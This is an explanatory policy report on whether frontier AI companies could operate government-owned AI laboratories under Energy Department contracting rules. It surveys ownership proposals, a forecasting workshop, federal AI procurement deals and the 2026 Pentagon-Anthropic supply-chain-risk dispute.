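# Whether frontier AI companies could run government-owned AI laboratories

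## How the US government has private organizations run its laboratories

The United States government owns a number of large laboratories that outside organizations run under contract. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, while a university, nonprofit or industrial company employs the scientists and manages the work. Officials call this arrangement government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO. Most of the laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, and their work ranges from nuclear weapons design to particle physics. Several proposals would extend the arrangement to artificial intelligence, with the government owning an AI laboratory and a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind running it.

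The arrangement began during the Second World War, when the government asked the University of California to operate a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, for the Manhattan Project, the program to build an atomic bomb. The government owned the site and everything on it, and the university provided the employees and managers. After the war, the Energy Department and its predecessor agencies used the same arrangement at other sites. By the 1990s it covered 19 laboratories, nearly a dozen production plants and numerous storage sites. Companies as well as universities operated them. The telephone company AT&T ran Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons engineering laboratory, until Lockheed Martin took over in 1993.

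### Property, staff and money

Under an ordinary research contract, the researchers work in their own building and may come to own the equipment they buy. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 35 Crosswalk*, a law firm's comparison of old and new federal rules, reproduces an older provision that let universities and research nonprofits take title to equipment they bought with public money. The provision made an exception for work at a government installation that would still need the equipment afterwards. That situation is normal at a GOCO laboratory, where the equipment stays on the government's site when the contractor leaves.

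The rules for a laboratory's results are more complicated than those for its buildings, because results may be reports, data, inventions or software, and different contract clauses govern each. Under the older rules in the same comparison, officials had to specify which technical data the contractor must deliver, because the standard data clauses did not require delivery of any. An official who wants the government to receive a particular result has to require its delivery in the contract.

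The staff work for the operator and are not civil servants. When the government changes operators, the new operator keeps most of the staff, because much of the laboratory's expertise would otherwise leave with them, and brings in its own senior managers. The older text of *Subpart 17.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, identified these arrangements partly by their need for "special protection covering the orderly transition of personnel and work" when contractors change. Such protection can bind the outgoing and incoming operators, but it cannot stop an individual scientist from resigning.

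The operator spends the government's money. The Energy Department's policy is to finance these contracts through advance payments and special accounts at financial institutions (Code of Federal Regulations, *970.3200 Policy*, 2000). The operator draws on the account to pay wages, suppliers and electricity bills, and the department reimburses only costs that the contract allows. A company can therefore run a laboratory far larger than it could afford to build, and it loses little if the research fails.

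In addition to covering the operator's costs, the government may pay it a fee, which for a company is the profit on the job. Under the rules on research centers, the government pays a fee when it judges one appropriate. AT&T took no fee for running Sandia.

### A rulebook in the middle of a rewrite

Two legal categories matter for a GOCO laboratory: the management and operating (M and O) contract and the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The FAR defines both, and the government is rewriting the FAR. After an executive order in 2025, the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, began posting new text part by part. Agencies adopted this text through "class deviations", which are agency-wide permissions to depart from the codified rule.

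The Department of Energy adopted the overhauled rules early. Its *PF 2025-52 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 35* (2025) instructed contracting offices to use the new Part 35, which covers FFRDCs, in place of the old one. *PF 2026-01 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 17* (2025) did the same for Part 17, which covers M and O contracts, effective November 3, 2025.

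The FAR Council has not yet issued a final rule. The law firm Wiley reports, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), that the council published proposed rules for both parts on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19 and no date for a final version. The old wording therefore remains in the code while agencies work from the new wording, and the final rule could differ from either. The two versions differ little on FFRDCs, because the council mostly put the same substance into plainer language. However, the council removed wording on M and O contracts that bears directly on AI companies.

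### The management and operating contract

GOCO (government-owned, contractor-operated) describes who owns and who runs a laboratory. A management and operating (M and O) contract is what the Energy Department mainly uses to set up this arrangement. The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 17 defines it as an agreement under which a contractor operates, maintains or supports a facility on the government's behalf. The facility must do research, development, testing or special production, the government must own or control it, and it must primarily serve one or more of the agency's major programs. The old definition required a facility "wholly or principally devoted" to those programs, which is perhaps slightly stricter. Because the government can control a facility without owning it, a data center that the agency leased could probably qualify.

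Only the Energy Department and other agencies with the necessary authority from Congress can sign an M and O contract, and the head of the agency must authorize it personally and in writing. It is unclear whether the Defense Department is still excluded from the M and O rules. Its supplement to the FAR, at *Subpart 217.6*, excludes it but identifies the rules by their old number, 17.6. Under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 17*, contracting officers have used a rewritten part since February 1, 2026, in which the M and O rules are at 17.7 and 17.6 covers purchases that other agencies make for the military. A defense official would need legal advice before relying on the exclusion or ignoring it.

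An M and O contractor may not supervise government personnel (except in training), exercise police or regulatory powers beyond guarding the plant, determine basic government policy or do the agency's own day-to-day management. Nor may an agency use an M and O contract where renting out government property would be more suitable. If an AI company needed only chips and electricity from the government, for example, a lease would be the right arrangement. These limits are weaker than they look, because the agency head's signature counts as sufficient proof that the contract complies with them.

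The Code of Federal Regulations' *970.4402-1 Policy* describes M and O contractors as organizations that the Energy Department selected for their technical and managerial expertise, which they apply to the missions in their contracts and to work plans the department has approved. According to Part 17, depending on that expertise often leaves the government with limited ability to create competition or to replace a contractor. Contracting officers must therefore take "extraordinary steps" before award to satisfy themselves that the contractor is capable, that the contract deals with conflicts of interest, and that the government keeps broad rights to involve itself in technical and managerial decisions. Under the old text, they only "should" take such steps. They must also review each contract at least once every five years.

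### The federally funded research and development center

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research body with a special legal status that exists to meet a long-term research or development need that existing government or contractor resources cannot meet as effectively. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 35, it gets access to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, and to government employees, facilities and equipment. An ordinary contractor does not get this access. In exchange, the FFRDC must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, disclose its affairs to its sponsor (the agency that funds the center and is responsible for it) and be free of organizational conflicts of interest.

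Profit-making companies are eligible to operate FFRDCs. Part 35 allows a university, a group of universities, a nonprofit or an industrial firm to run one, and the codified version, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, has the same list. An industrial firm has to run the center as an autonomous organization or as an "identifiable separate operating unit" of the parent. OpenAI or Google could therefore run one, but not as part of an existing research department.

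A sponsoring agreement between the government and the center states the center's purpose, how the parties would wind down their relationship, who would then own the capital assets, and what happens to any retained earnings. It also specifies whether the center may accept work from anyone besides the sponsor. The agreement forbids the center to compete for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC, but this ban need not cover the parent company's other business. The term may not exceed five years, and each renewal may add up to five more. The codified *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* already included all of these terms.

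Before founding a new center, the sponsor must inform the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and, unless a law requires the center, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead. It also needs enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work, and the head of the agency must approve. The Defense Department, the armed services, Homeland Security and NASA must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before they spend defense appropriations on a center that did not exist before June 1986.

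The hardest condition for an AI laboratory to meet is probably that the sponsor must verify that existing alternatives cannot effectively meet the need, since frontier AI models are already on sale. An official would have to identify a need that buying these models would not meet as well, such as research that must use classified data or control over how a model is trained. A similar limit applies to work for other agencies, which a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) may do only when the private sector does not otherwise offer it.

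### Where the two overlap

A laboratory can be both a government facility run under a management and operating (M and O) contract and a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). At the Energy Department, one document can cover both arrangements. A standard clause, the Code of Federal Regulations' *970.5235-1 Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2000), makes the M and O contract the sponsoring agreement, so the contractor must follow the M and O rules and also meet the duties of an FFRDC.

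FFRDC status and an M and O contract can each exist without the other. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, runs FFRDCs for the military from its own offices rather than in a government laboratory. A weapons plant can have an M and O contract without being an FFRDC, since an FFRDC may not do quantity production or manufacturing unless legislation authorizes it. It is uncertain how that restriction would apply to AI, because Part 35 does not define quantity production and whoever wrote the rule presumably had physical goods in mind. Training a model looks like research, but running it around the clock to answer requests from dozens of agencies looks more like a service, and a cautious sponsor might ask Congress to authorize it expressly.

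### How an AI company differs from the usual operator

Only a few companies, known as frontier AI companies, can train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a company gathers text, computer code and other data, then runs a training program on many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The chips and the data centers that house them, known as compute, make up much of the cost. A training run produces model weights, the numbers that constitute the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. The company trains the model further to shape its behavior, tests it, and sells access through chat assistants, coding tools and interfaces that other businesses build on. The revenue and investors' money help pay for the next run.

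A weapons laboratory has one customer, the government. The University of California had no warhead business of its own to protect when it ran Los Alamos, and nobody else was waiting to buy the laboratory's designs. An AI company would do nearly the same work for the government as for its paying customers, and it would want the same engineers for both. An AI laboratory's output is also easier to take away. A particle accelerator stays where it is when the operator leaves, but model weights are files, and departing staff can take the know-how behind them.

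The rewrite of Part 17 removes a criterion that an AI company would have had difficulty meeting. The codified Subpart 17.6 lists the features of an M and O relationship, and agencies could authorize M and O contracts only in situations consistent with that list. One feature is that the work is "wholly or at least substantially separate from the contractor's other business". An AI company could have argued that "separate" means separate staff, accounts and premises, however similar the work, and that the list was a set of general criteria, not a strict test. The rewritten part omits the list, including its line about the orderly transition of personnel. Energy Department officials using the new text who want either protection have to find it in another rule or put it in the contract. The requirement of a separate operating unit still applies to laboratories that are also FFRDCs.

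### The example laboratory

Suppose the federal government sets up an AI laboratory that costs $10 billion a year. The government owns the laboratory, the Energy Department sponsors it, and a frontier AI company runs it under a five-year contract. The laboratory trains frontier models and runs them for public purposes, such as scientific research or the defense of government computer networks.

This example laboratory could have a single M and O contract that also serves as its FFRDC sponsoring agreement. The Secretary of Energy would have to personally authorize the contract. The operator would handle about $50 billion over the five years, nearly all of it to cover costs, and each percentage point of fee would add $100 million a year. The company would employ the laboratory's researchers in a unit separate from the one that builds its commercial products.

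Before the five years were up, the department would have to review whether the need still existed, whether another source could now meet it, and whether the laboratory had stayed objective and controlled its costs. If the department was thinking of replacing the company, it would also have to consider how the change would affect work in progress and whether qualified bidders were likely to compete. Only a few organizations in this field could bid, and most of them would be the company's commercial rivals.

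## Deciding what the government would own

In the example laboratory, the government owns the buildings and the chips. The contract would still have to specify who owns the models that the company trains there. Several writers and politicians want the government to own shares in the AI companies instead, or the companies themselves. Only some of these choices leave an AI company operating a government laboratory.

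| What the government owns | Who runs the work | Is an AI company an operator? |
|---|---|---|
| The site and the compute | The company, under contract | Yes, unless it only rents the chips for its own projects |
| The site, the compute and the model weights | The company, under contract | Yes |
| Shares in the company | The company, in its own laboratory | No, the government is an investor |
| The whole company | Managers whom the government appoints | No, unless the government hires another company to run it |

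### What each kind of ownership would give the government

If the government owned only the site and the compute, the company would train models on public chips and keep the weights, leaving the government with a data center but no model when the contract ended. The company would have good reason to accept, since the public would pay for the most expensive part of the work. Belfield (2024) estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a cluster of chips typically costs about ten times as much to build as a single frontier training run on it. Belfield also expected a leading cluster in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the example laboratory would spend $50 billion in total over five years. If that forecast is roughly right, the government would have to lease much of its compute or settle for a smaller cluster.

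If the government also owned the weights, it could run the model, alter it and hand it to a different operator. But a frontier model loses value within months, when a newer one appears (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). To train the next model with a new operator, the government would also need the training code, the data and the records of earlier experiments. The company may have brought some of these from its commercial business.

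If the government owned shares in an AI company, it would get part of the profits and a vote on who sits on the board, but it could not assign work to the company's researchers. The company would go on running its own laboratory with its own equipment. If the government owned the whole company, the researchers would work for a government body, and the company would no longer be an outside contractor. In theory the government could then hire a rival to run what it had bought, but none of the proposals below includes this.

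### The proposals closest to an operating contract

None of these proposals sets out an operating contract like those the Energy Department uses. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, comes closest. It outlines an international body that would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The body would contract the development out to one or more companies, and the paper gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. The body would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and it would own the resulting models and other intellectual property.

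The owner here would be a group of countries, so US contracting rules would not settle what it owned. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, enough to win most votes but not to choose the company alone, which would take two-thirds. Member countries would also agree to stop frontier training outside the project unless the project approved it. A company working for the project would therefore need permission to train frontier models of its own, whereas the operator of the example laboratory would keep a commercial business that trains competing models.

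The outline doesn't specify whether the company's staff would work in the project's data centers or in their own offices, or how the members would replace a company that did badly. An operating contract would have to settle both. The author presents the plan as unfinished. In a footnote to another edition of the same text, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports having become more hesitant about the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

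Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies, modeled on the Joint Strike Fighter program. In that program, Lockheed Martin developed the F-35 aircraft as lead contractor, with subcontractors from the participating countries. The AI partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train a frontier model on it. American security agencies would protect the site, and the US government would probably make the decisions after consulting the allies and companies. A lead contractor would work with equipment that the partnership had bought, so its role would be close to that of a laboratory operator. But Belfield wants companies and investors to put in their own money and to profit, so the government would not be the sole owner. Belfield concedes that the fighter program became notorious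 for delays and cost overruns.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted, more than proposed, some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure location. He thought outright nationalization possible but expected something subtler. The AI companies might relate to the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or they might form a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. Boeing and Lockheed Martin mainly sell the department aircraft and other equipment, so the comparison suggests a vendor, a company that sells the government something it makes and controls itself. But Lockheed Martin also ran Sandia, a government-owned laboratory, so one company can be both a vendor and a laboratory operator. Aschenbrenner left such details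 for later.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. We can infer little about ownership from the historical comparison. The University of California ran Los Alamos for the original Manhattan Project, so a similar program could have an AI company as operator, but "acquiring" AGI could equally mean buying it.

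### Shares in the companies

In 2026 both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders supported the idea of a government shareholding. Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The article also reported that Anthropic was staying out. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) reported that Trump spoke of giving the public "a partnership in this revolution".

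OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a smaller version, in which every leading US developer would give 5 percent of its equity to a public fund modeled on the one that pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's share would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, which drew on reporting by the Financial Times. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part.

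In June, Senator Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give a government fund 50 percent of the voting shares of US AI companies. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. Those payments would total roughly $340 billion a year, or about 5 percent of the fund's value.

The method has a precedent. In August 2025 the government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares.

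None of these plans would make an AI company an operator. A 5 percent stake would bring the government money but very little influence. With half the votes, the government could have a large say in who sat on the board, but the company would still own the laboratory and the weights, and its directors would have other shareholders to consider. The government would still need a contract with the company to have a particular model trained on classified data.

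### Turning failed companies into public laboratories

Schneier and Sanders, who published the most recent of these proposals in August 2026, want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors turn against them. They think this could happen because frontier models are expensive to train and soon out of date, while open-source and Chinese developers give away models only a few months behind. The government would then split each company in two. It would manage product development the way it manages national laboratories, and it would treat the data centers as a public utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices.

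Schneier and Sanders want OpenAI and Anthropic to become government agencies, with pay in line with the civil service, and they accept that some highly paid researchers would leave. The comparison with national laboratories is misleading here because contractors run most of those laboratories, and Schneier and Sanders are not proposing an operating contract.

Their plan could be adapted to create a government-owned laboratory run by a contractor. If an AI company failed, the government could buy its equipment and weights, then hire another organization to employ the researchers. More of them would probably stay than if an agency employed them, since a contractor has more freedom over pay. Buying a failed company's assets would also be much cheaper than buying a healthy company. The obvious weakness is that the government would have to wait for a company to fail, and OpenAI was valued at $852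 billion five months before the article appeared.

### A forecast of what the government will do

The best available estimate of how likely any of this is comes from a three-hour online workshop in 2025, described in the report *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*. The 11 participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. Participants made private estimates, saw one another's figures and reasons, looked at historical data and held a discussion before giving final estimates, which did not have to agree.

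The organizers asked about the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Specifically, research teams working on better algorithms and designs would make ten times their usual progress with its help. The participants had to assume that someone in the United States would develop such a system by the end of 2035, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project would do it. A project counted as government-led only if it met two conditions:

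- The government decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model.
- The government acquires the final model, and so decides how or whether to use it. The company may keep a copy.

Under this definition, a project would fail the second condition if the government owned the site and chips but the company kept the weights. An operating contract that gave the government the weights and final authority over training would meet both conditions. Buying shares would not be enough to meet either.

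The participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34 percent on average, with a 90 percent interval of 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. The participants divided the total among five forms the project could take.

| Form of the project | Average estimate | Where the work takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | 14% | Two or more laboratories, whoever owns them |
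| Single private contractor | 9% | The company's own laboratory, by agreement |
| Government laboratory | 4% | One government laboratory from start to finish |
| Nationalization | 4% | A private laboratory at first, then a government one |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | The company's own laboratory, under a legal order |

The example laboratory would count as a "government laboratory", a category that covers any laboratory majority-owned by a government agency. It would not count as a "private contractor", because in that case the work stays in the company's own laboratory. The organizers' examples of government laboratories included Lawrence Livermore, which a private-sector partner operates for the Energy Department, and the Naval Research Laboratory, which the Navy runs itself. A consortium or a nationalized project might also use a contractor-run government site. The participants' figures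 therefore allow at most 22 percent for this arrangement (14 plus 4 plus 4), and the figure they imply is surely much lower.

The participants' reasons are more encouraging for an operating contract than the 4 percent is. Four participants doubted a government laboratory because such laboratories are far behind the companies in compute and especially in talent. This is a strong objection to a laboratory relying on its existing staff, but a frontier AI company would bring its own people and methods. None of the reasons listed in the report involves that possibility. The reasons given in favor of a government laboratory were that the government might ban private AGI research and hire the researchers, or might nationalize a company before the decisive project began.

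Consortia did best because four participants thought the government would not want to pick a winner among several competitive companies. Two others worried that rivalry between the companies would hinder a consortium. Nationalization and compulsion did badly mainly for political reasons, and two participants added that the government doesn't need to compel companies to build something they are already trying to build. If a government-led project succeeded, the participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it, which leaves 54 percent for a civilian agency such as the Energy Department.

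These numbers deserve only moderate weight. The group had just eleven people, and the discussion hardly changed their estimates. The organizers had also sorted 35 past American innovations into groups, and government-led projects accounted for 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of the AI developments. With each group weighted equally, the organizers' statistical tool gave 59 percent, which was higher than the participants' estimates. The question was also narrow, because a government laboratory could be well worth having even if it were not the first to build such a system.

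### The case for government ownership and the case against

Advocates of government ownership mostly start with security. Aschenbrenner argues that a private company cannot protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), given its military power. He adds that competing companies will be tempted to skimp on safety, when they might need to stop training for months to be sure a model is safe. Schneier and Sanders care more about whom the models serve. They argue that publicly owned AI could be open to inspection, free of advertisers' influence and less wasteful, since companies would no longer duplicate one another's training runs. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of government shareholdings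 overlook their civic benefits.

Security is a good reason for a government site with government guards and vetting, but it does not obviously require the government to own a company. Belfield warns that security measures such as citizenship rules, intrusive background checks and windowless rooms would make it harder to recruit and keep researchers and would slow the research down. An operating contract would not avoid these problems, because the company's staff would have to work under the same conditions.

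Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both outright government ownership and what he calls "soft" nationalization, which includes equity stakes. He argues mainly that a society finds out which ideas work through competition. Once the government is a co-owner, he says, officials must decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and the market stagnates. He would address the risks of AI through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. His objection is strongest against Forethought's plan, which would restrict frontier training outside one project. It is weaker against a single government laboratory that leaves every company free to compete, although the government would still be choosing one company for a valuable contract.

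In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI development to companies in which people and governments worldwide can buy shares. The host government would regulate these companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom trusts long-established property and company law more than a new institution created for AGI. He also argues that foreign rivals that own shares in an American company would have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

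Bostrom also claims that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than a US government project, which would shut out the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two by their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. A US project scores about 0.96, and worldwide share ownership perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and both arrangements are extremely unequal. A stronger point is that the government already has great control over defense companies without owning them. It is their main buyer, grants their security clearances, stations its own employees in their plants, and can order them to put its contracts first.

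Bostrom mostly argues against taking companies from their shareholders. A contract that a company freely accepts takes nothing from its shareholders, and he allows for partnerships between companies and government. His remaining objection is the cost. Private investors already pay for frontier AI, so the public would need a good reason to spend $10 billion a year on it.

Practical obstacles also make it doubtful that the government will nationalize the whole industry. Belfield notes that the government would have to pay market price, which could run to trillions of dollars, or seize the companies and face years of legal and political opposition. It also has little recent experience with large nationalizations. Google and Meta have built their AI work into the rest of their business, so their laboratories would be difficult to separate. The government can instead add controls one at a time,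 such as requiring approval for large training runs or security clearances for key staff.

Officials who only want to be able to stop a model can use such controls without owning anything. Tom's Hardware reported that in June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and export controls kept two of Anthropic's models out of service worldwide for most of the month, although the government owned neither company. Ownership becomes useful when officials want work that the companies would not do for their own customers, or a model they can keep running whatever the company decides.

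For the example laboratory, the government should therefore own the site, the weights of the models trained there and as much of the compute as it can afford. It does not need shares in the operator and would be better off without them. If it held shares, it would profit from a company it was supposed to supervise, and rival bidders would suspect that the competition was unfair. Altman's plan would ease that suspicion, because the government would hold the same percentage of every leading company, but it would still have a financial stake in the companies it supervised.

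## Telling an operator from a vendor

The federal government already buys a lot from AI companies, and both sides tend to call these deals partnerships. Most of them are sales, which make the company a vendor rather than an operator. When an official hears that a company "already works with the national laboratories", the official can ask six questions to find out which it is.

| Question | Standard operator | Standard vendor |
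|---|---|---|
| Who owns the weights? | The government | The company |
| Who owns the compute? | The government | The company or its cloud provider |
| Who employs the staff? | The operator, to run the government's laboratory | The company, to build its own products |
| Who sets the work program? | The company proposes, the sponsor approves | The company |
| Who may refuse a use? | The sponsor | The company, through its terms of use |
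| Who keeps the know-how at the end? | The government and the next operator | The company |

The operator's answers adapt the Energy Department's usual practice to AI, since no AI company appears to run a laboratory of this kind yet.

### Working through the questions

At the example laboratory, the government would own the weights, so a departing operator would have no claim to them. A vendor still owns its weights when a copy is on a government computer, just as an office that installs a word processor does not own the program. But government ownership does not prove that a company is an operator. The Air Force owns its F-35s, and Lockheed Martin is still their vendor. A company that sold the government a finished model outright would also be a vendor.

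Where a model runs is the least useful evidence for an official deciding whether a company is an operator or a vendor. Vendors usually run their models in their own data centers or a cloud provider's, but they may install a model on the customer's machines if the customer's data is too secret to leave the building.

Operators and vendors both employ their own people, but the end of a contract would affect those people differently. Most of an operator's employees would stay at the government laboratory under a new employer, while a vendor's engineers would keep building the same product for its other customers.

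The most important difference is who has the final say over the work program. An operator works to a plan that the department has approved, whereas a vendor decides for itself which model to train next. A big customer may well get a special version if it asks for one, but the vendor can refuse.

An operator's sponsor decides, within the law, what the laboratory's models are used for. A vendor normally sets terms that rule out some uses, though it can give up those terms in negotiation and still be a vendor.

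When an operator's contract ends, the laboratory keeps the know-how of the staff who stay and whatever records and code the contract required the operator to deliver. A vendor's customer keeps only its experience of using the product.

Some real deals have features of both an operator and a vendor arrangement. A company that sets its own work program and employs nobody to run a government laboratory is a vendor, regardless of who owns the computers.

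### What the government has bought so far

| Deal | Answers that moved toward an operator's | Answers that stayed a vendor's |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department agreements, 2025 | Refusal, for companies that accept "any lawful use"; work program, slightly | Weights, compute, staff, know-how |
| Low-price federal licences, 2025 | None | All six |
| OpenAI's model on the Venado supercomputer, 2025 | Compute | Weights, staff, work program, know-how and probably some say over uses |
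| Energy Department memoranda, 2025, and Genesis Mission consortium, 2026 | None | All six |

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department made awards with the same ceiling to OpenAI in June and to Google and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in July. At their ceilings, the four agreements would cost $800 million, about one month of the example laboratory's budget.

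Anthropic's agreement is the best documented because the parties went to court. The money was for integrating AI across the department, which had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic supplied the model to the department or a main contractor and had no further role in deployment. It could not read the department's prompts, or alter the model or shut it down once it was running. To update the model, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers then tested. The department got a model made for customers like itself, so it had some influence over the work program, but it did not direct Anthropic's research.

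The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, negotiated the low-price licences in August and September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1, Google 47 cents per agency and xAI 42 cents. The companies were presumably offering a trial at those prices in the hope of later sales.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a term allowing "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services. A company that accepts this term gives up its right to refuse a lawful use, but it keeps its weights, its staff and its research plans.

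### Vendors inside the national laboratories

OpenAI's work at Los Alamos looks more like an operating role, because the model runs on the government's machine. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers there would share with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. It also promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances, which suggests that it kept some say over how the laboratories used its model. But the laboratory's operator is Triad National Security, a company that the University of California, Texas A&M and the nonprofit Battelle set up, and OpenAI is a supplier.

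Some of the know-how even went from the laboratories to the vendor. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes an event where more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave feedback for the design of future systems.

The same announcement covered OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department. It was one of 24 that the department made public on December 18, 2025, for the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025) also lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, along with chipmakers, cloud companies and a consulting firm. The signers had either answered a request for information or already had projects with the department. OpenAI's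 memorandum sets up a way to share information and leaves projects to later agreements, so it gives the company nothing to operate.

The Genesis Mission Consortium, which followed in February 2026, does have an outside administrator, but it is not an AI company. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026), the administrator is TechWerx, which the research institute RTI International operates for the department. The consortium is meant to match members with partners, publicize funding and host working groups.

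The White House announced larger sums in July. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes 278 selected projects and contributions from more than 15 agencies, but does not name an AI company. The part of the mission most like the example laboratory is the American Science and Security Platform, which the Energy Department built to connect researchers with data, compute and AI tools. If the department hired an AI company to run this platform and train models on it, the company would be an operator. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have done so, and no other 2026 deal seems closer to such an arrangement.

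### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for military customers had always barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, though Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. In fall 2025, Anthropic and the department were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, when the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on these two uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

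Matters got worse after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

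The dispute then moved quickly:

- **February 24:** Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or else use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders, to obtain Claude without restrictions.
- **February 26:** Amodei publicly refused.
- **February 27:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business that had nothing to do with the military.
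- **March 3:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, relying on two different laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.
- **March 9:** Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington, because the two laws lead to different courts.
- **March 26:** Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and blocked the measures before her while the case went on.
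- **April 8:** The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. As MeriTalk reported, contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts.
- **August 27:** Judge Lin struck down the first designation for good. She also blocked the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) recounts.
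- **September 25:** The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

The courts could reach opposite results partly because the laws define the risk differently. The first law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and the government had by then backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access to deployed models. Judge Lin concluded that officials violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public.

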